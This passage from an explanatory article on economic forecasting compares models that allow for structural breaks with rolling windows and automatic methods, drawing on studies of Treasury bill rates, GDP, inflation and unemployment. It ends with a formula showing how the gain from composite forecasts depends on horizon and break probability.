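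On log scores, however, rolling windows did best most often. Among the quarterly series, the simplest of them, an autoregression on one past value fitted to the last five years, was most often the best. The break models' average log-score measure was 3.5% to 6.5% worse than the competitors' for quarterly data and 6% to 16% worse for monthly data. These average differences were not statistically significant either, although the direction was the same in almost every monthly series.

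Since the point forecasts were about equally accurate, Bauwens and colleagues attribute the difference at least partly to the width of the distributions. For example, if a forecast is centred correctly but its standard deviation is 50% too large, its squared error is unaffected, while its expected log score falls by 0.13.

Their tests of the priors fit this explanation. Changing the priors altered the average squared-error measure by at most 2.2%, but in one case it worsened the log-score measure of a Koop–Potter model by 13%. The team used the same fairly vague priors for every series and required the coefficients and the noise level to change on the same dates. They suspect that priors chosen for each series would do better. This is plausible, but the comparison would be fair only if they chose those priors before seeing the outcomes.

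The financial crisis did not change the overall result. From 2007 onwards, break models had the lowest squared error in 59% to 86% of series, depending on the data and horizon, while models without breaks still had the best log score in most series.

### When the volatility changes

Other studies find that break models give better forecast distributions, but they compare these models with a weaker alternative. Maheu and Gordon forecast quarterly US GDP growth one quarter ahead, using data from 1947 to 2003. Their no-break model weighted the entire history equally, whereas a rolling window would have dropped the early decades.

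The two models' point forecasts were almost equally accurate. The break model's total log score was 15.6 higher, or about 0.07 per quarter. The break model was also better at predicting whether the economy would grow, with an average error 10% lower.

Average growth stayed close to 1% a quarter while its variance fell from 1.8 in the 1950s to 1.2 by the late 1960s and 0.4 after 1990. A model that ignores this change still centres its forecasts roughly correctly, but by the 1990s its intervals are much too wide. A five-year rolling window would also have adapted to the lower variance, without modelling breaks. This probably explains why break models outperformed models fitted to the full history here but did worse than rolling windows in the broader comparison.

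van den Hauwe and colleagues illustrate the same change with forecasts of GDP growth from the end of 2002, up to ten years ahead. Ignoring breaks gave forecast distributions that were too wide at the start. Their model found no shift in average growth but clear shifts in volatility, so its first forecasts were tighter. They did not score the forecasts, and tighter intervals carry a risk of their own. The recession of 2008 and 2009 brought falls in output that would have looked very unlikely to a forecaster who assumed that the calm would last.

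Allowing for breaks seems to reduce forecast accuracy only slightly when there are none. When Maheu and Gordon simulated a stable series, the root mean squared error was 0.562 with the break model and 0.560 without it. They set the chance of a break at 1% per period, and a higher setting would have reduced accuracy more.

### Breaks with a known policy behind them

Models of this kind can forecast without an explanation for past breaks, but a forecaster who wants to use those breaks as a guide to the next policy change needs one. Two of the six Treasury bill breaks have a clear policy explanation. In October 1979 the Federal Reserve stopped holding short-term interest rates close to a target and tried to control the growth of money instead, which allowed rates to swing widely. It gave up this approach in the autumn of 1982. The model placed breaks in the same months as these two changes,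 and the noise variance between the breaks was 2.5, compared with 0.26 before and 0.16 after.

This match is better evidence than the German one because the analysts did not centre any priors on the policy dates. Volatility also rose when the policy began and fell when it ended. Bauwens and colleagues fitted their version of the model to monthly data from 1959 and again found breaks in 1979 and 1982. They dated two others to 1960 and 1966 but did not find the 1989 break, which determines the forecast from 1997 that assumes no new breaks. In quarterly data, they found only the 1979 and 1982 breaks.

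Identifying the cause of a change afterwards does not mean that anyone could have forecast its effect. In September 1979, a composite forecast would have drawn on four past regimes, none with a noise variance above 0.27. It would probably have assigned a very low probability to a regime nearly ten times as volatile.

The fall in rates in 2001 was also a policy decision. The Federal Reserve cut its target from 6.5% to 1.75% that year as the economy went into recession. The composite forecast could allow for such a fall without predicting the recession or the Fed's response, because rates that low had occurred in earlier regimes.

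Maheu and Gordon found three main breaks in inflation. They associate one around 1950 with the Korean War and rising commodity prices, one in 1972 with the oil shock that followed, and one in the early 1980s with the Federal Reserve's change of policy. Their model used current data to predict inflation a year later, so a break in 1972 can reflect prices in 1973. By 1973 the model gave an 87% probability to a break in the first three quarters of 1972, and its forecasts then adjusted to higher inflation while those of the no-break model hardly moved. The only evidence linking the breaks to these events is their timing. Economists also disagree about why GDP volatility fell in the 1980s, and have credited monetary policy, better inventory management and good luck.

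When lockdowns began in 2020, US unemployment rose from 4.4% in March to 14.8% in April, but it fell back to 6.7% by December. A forecaster who treated April as the start of a lasting regime would have overestimated the December rate by about eight points. In April, no one could tell from the series alone whether the change would last. Knowing that many employers had closed temporarily was more useful than any estimate from past breaks.

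A shock like the rise in unemployment in spring 2020 also makes later forecasts worse. Suppose monthly changes in unemployment normally have a standard deviation of 0.2 points, and a forecaster estimates it from a ten-year rolling window. That one rise of 10.4 points increases the estimate to almost 1.0, so the forecast intervals stay about five times too wide until spring 2030. A changepoint model can confine the shock to its own short regime. But if that regime enters the distribution shared across regimes, the simulated future will include shocks of the same size, and the forecaster has to decide whether another lockdown is as likely as the model implies.

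Break models improved forecasts only slightly in calmer times. For monthly unemployment between 1980 and 2011, Bauwens and colleagues' best break model reduced the root mean squared error by less than 0.1%, both one month and twelve months ahead.

### How long ago the break happened

Business forecasters often use automatic methods that don't explicitly model breaks. Sprangers, Challu and colleagues (2026), in *SynForecast*, measured how much a single break harms three of these methods. They simulated panels of 300 monthly series, each 144 months long, and made a copy of each with one permanent jump in level, three times the series' typical standard deviation. The copies were otherwise identical to the originals, so any difference in accuracy comes from the jump.

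Each method forecast the last 18 months. Seasonal Naive repeats the value from the same month a year earlier. AutoETS is an automatic form of exponential smoothing fitted to the whole history. NHITS is a neural network that here used only the latest 18 months as input. The table gives the average absolute error, scaled so that errors are comparable across series of different sizes.

| Position of the jump | Seasonal Naive | AutoETS | NHITS |
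|---|---|---|---|
| No jump | 1.01 | 0.81 | 0.72 |
| 72 months before the forecast | 1.01 | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| 18 months before | 1.01 | 0.89 | 1.05 |
| 6 months before | 2.15 | 0.96 | 2.11 |
| 1 month before | 2.63 | 2.25 | 2.62 |
| 6 months into the forecast | 2.15 | 2.09 | 2.05 |

NHITS was the most accurate method when there was no jump or an old one, but its error almost tripled when the jump came six months before the forecast. AutoETS had almost fully adapted after six months. All three methods did badly when the jump was only one month old. The figure for NHITS at 18 months is uncertain because it varied a lot between repetitions.

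The experiment did not include a changepoint model, but a calculation indicates how quickly one could adapt. Suppose the old level is known, the noise is independent from month to month, a break has a 1% chance each month, and the size of a jump has a prior standard deviation three times that of the noise. After one observation three noise standard deviations above the old level, the probability of a break is about 16%. After a second such observation, it is about 92%. In these favourable conditions, the model would have adapted only a little after one month but mostly after two. The simulated series had correlated noise, which would delay the adaptation.

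A composite forecast can widen its interval to allow for a jump after the forecast begins, but it cannot shift its central estimate in the right direction unless past regimes suggest the direction of the next change.

Prophet's default settings would put it at a disadvantage in this experiment. With 126 months of history, the last candidate changepoint would fall about 25 months before the forecast, too early to capture a jump that occurred 18, six or one months before it. Even with a later candidate, a change in slope could only approximate a sudden change in level. A business that has just changed its prices or closed a branch should therefore model the effect of that change directly.

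Much recent work uses *pretrained* models, which learn general patterns from many series and then forecast a new one without being fitted to it. Sprangers and colleagues tested small pretrained models on real series from the M4 forecasting competition, though not specifically on series with breaks. Pretraining on synthetic data reduced error by up to 34% when the new series had a few dozen observations. With the full history, training on the actual series was better at every frequency, and a classical method had the lowest error in nine of ten comparisons.

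Their pretrained models failed on hourly data because the synthetic training series had no daily cycles. Adding such cycles cut the error by 43% to 63%. A model trained without level shifts may have similar trouble with breaks. Some developers already include level shifts. For example, the synthetic part of the training data for TimesFM, a much larger pretrained model, contains step functions. The researchers who added the daily cycles work for Nixtla, which develops the software they used to generate the series. Their models are hundreds of times smaller than the leading pretrained ones, so their results may not carry over to larger models.

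### Why horizon and distance matter

A simplified version of the composite forecast explains why the gains were so uneven. Suppose a series varies around a mean *m* with noise variance *s*². By the end of the forecast there is a probability *q* that at least one break has occurred, in which case the new mean comes from a shared distribution with mean μ and variance ω². The expected squared errors are

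no-new-break forecast: *s*² + *q*[ω² + (*m* − μ)²]

composite forecast: *s*² + *q*[ω² + (*m* − μ)²] − *q*²(*m* − μ)²

The composite forecast gains *q*²(*m* − μ)², where *q* is the probability of a break. Over short horizons *q* is small, so its square makes the gain negligible. The gain is zero if the current regime's mean equals the average across all regimes, because a new break is then as likely to raise the mean as to lower it.

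Suppose an interest rate is in a regime with a mean of 8%, while regime means average 5% with a standard deviation of two points. The noise has a standard deviation of one point, and a regime has a one-in-sixty chance of ending each month.

| Horizon | Chance of a break | RMSE, no new break | RMSE, composite | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 2% | 1.10 | 1.10 | 0.1% |
| 1 year | 18% | 1.84 | 1.75 | 5% |
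| 5 years | 64% | 3.04 | 2.37 | 22% |

These numbers resemble the empirical results, where the gains were a few per cent at horizons within a year and larger in the Treasury bill test, which extended to five years. They also help explain why rolling windows succeed. Over a month or a quarter, a forecaster mainly needs good estimates of the current mean and volatility, and a window of recent data can provide both.

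The gain shrinks as regimes become less alike. If the standard deviation between regimes is five points instead of two, the five-year reduction falls from 22% to 8%, because past regimes provide little information about where the next one will be. Pesaran and colleagues credit their result to a shared distribution that the data determine "reasonably precisely". Their own estimates give some reason to doubt that precision, since the 95% credible interval for the average coefficient on the previous month's rate runs from 0.62 to 1.22, which includes both rates that return to normal within months and rates that grow without limit.

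A forecaster also has to estimate how often breaks occur. If the assumed probability is *q*′ and the true one is *q*, the gain becomes (2*qq*′ − *q*′²)(*m* − μ)². This is positive only if *q*′ is less than twice *q*. In the one-year example, a forecaster who assumes an 18% chance of a break will do worse than one who ignores breaks if the true chance is below 9%. Few economic series contain enough breaks to distinguish those two probabilities.
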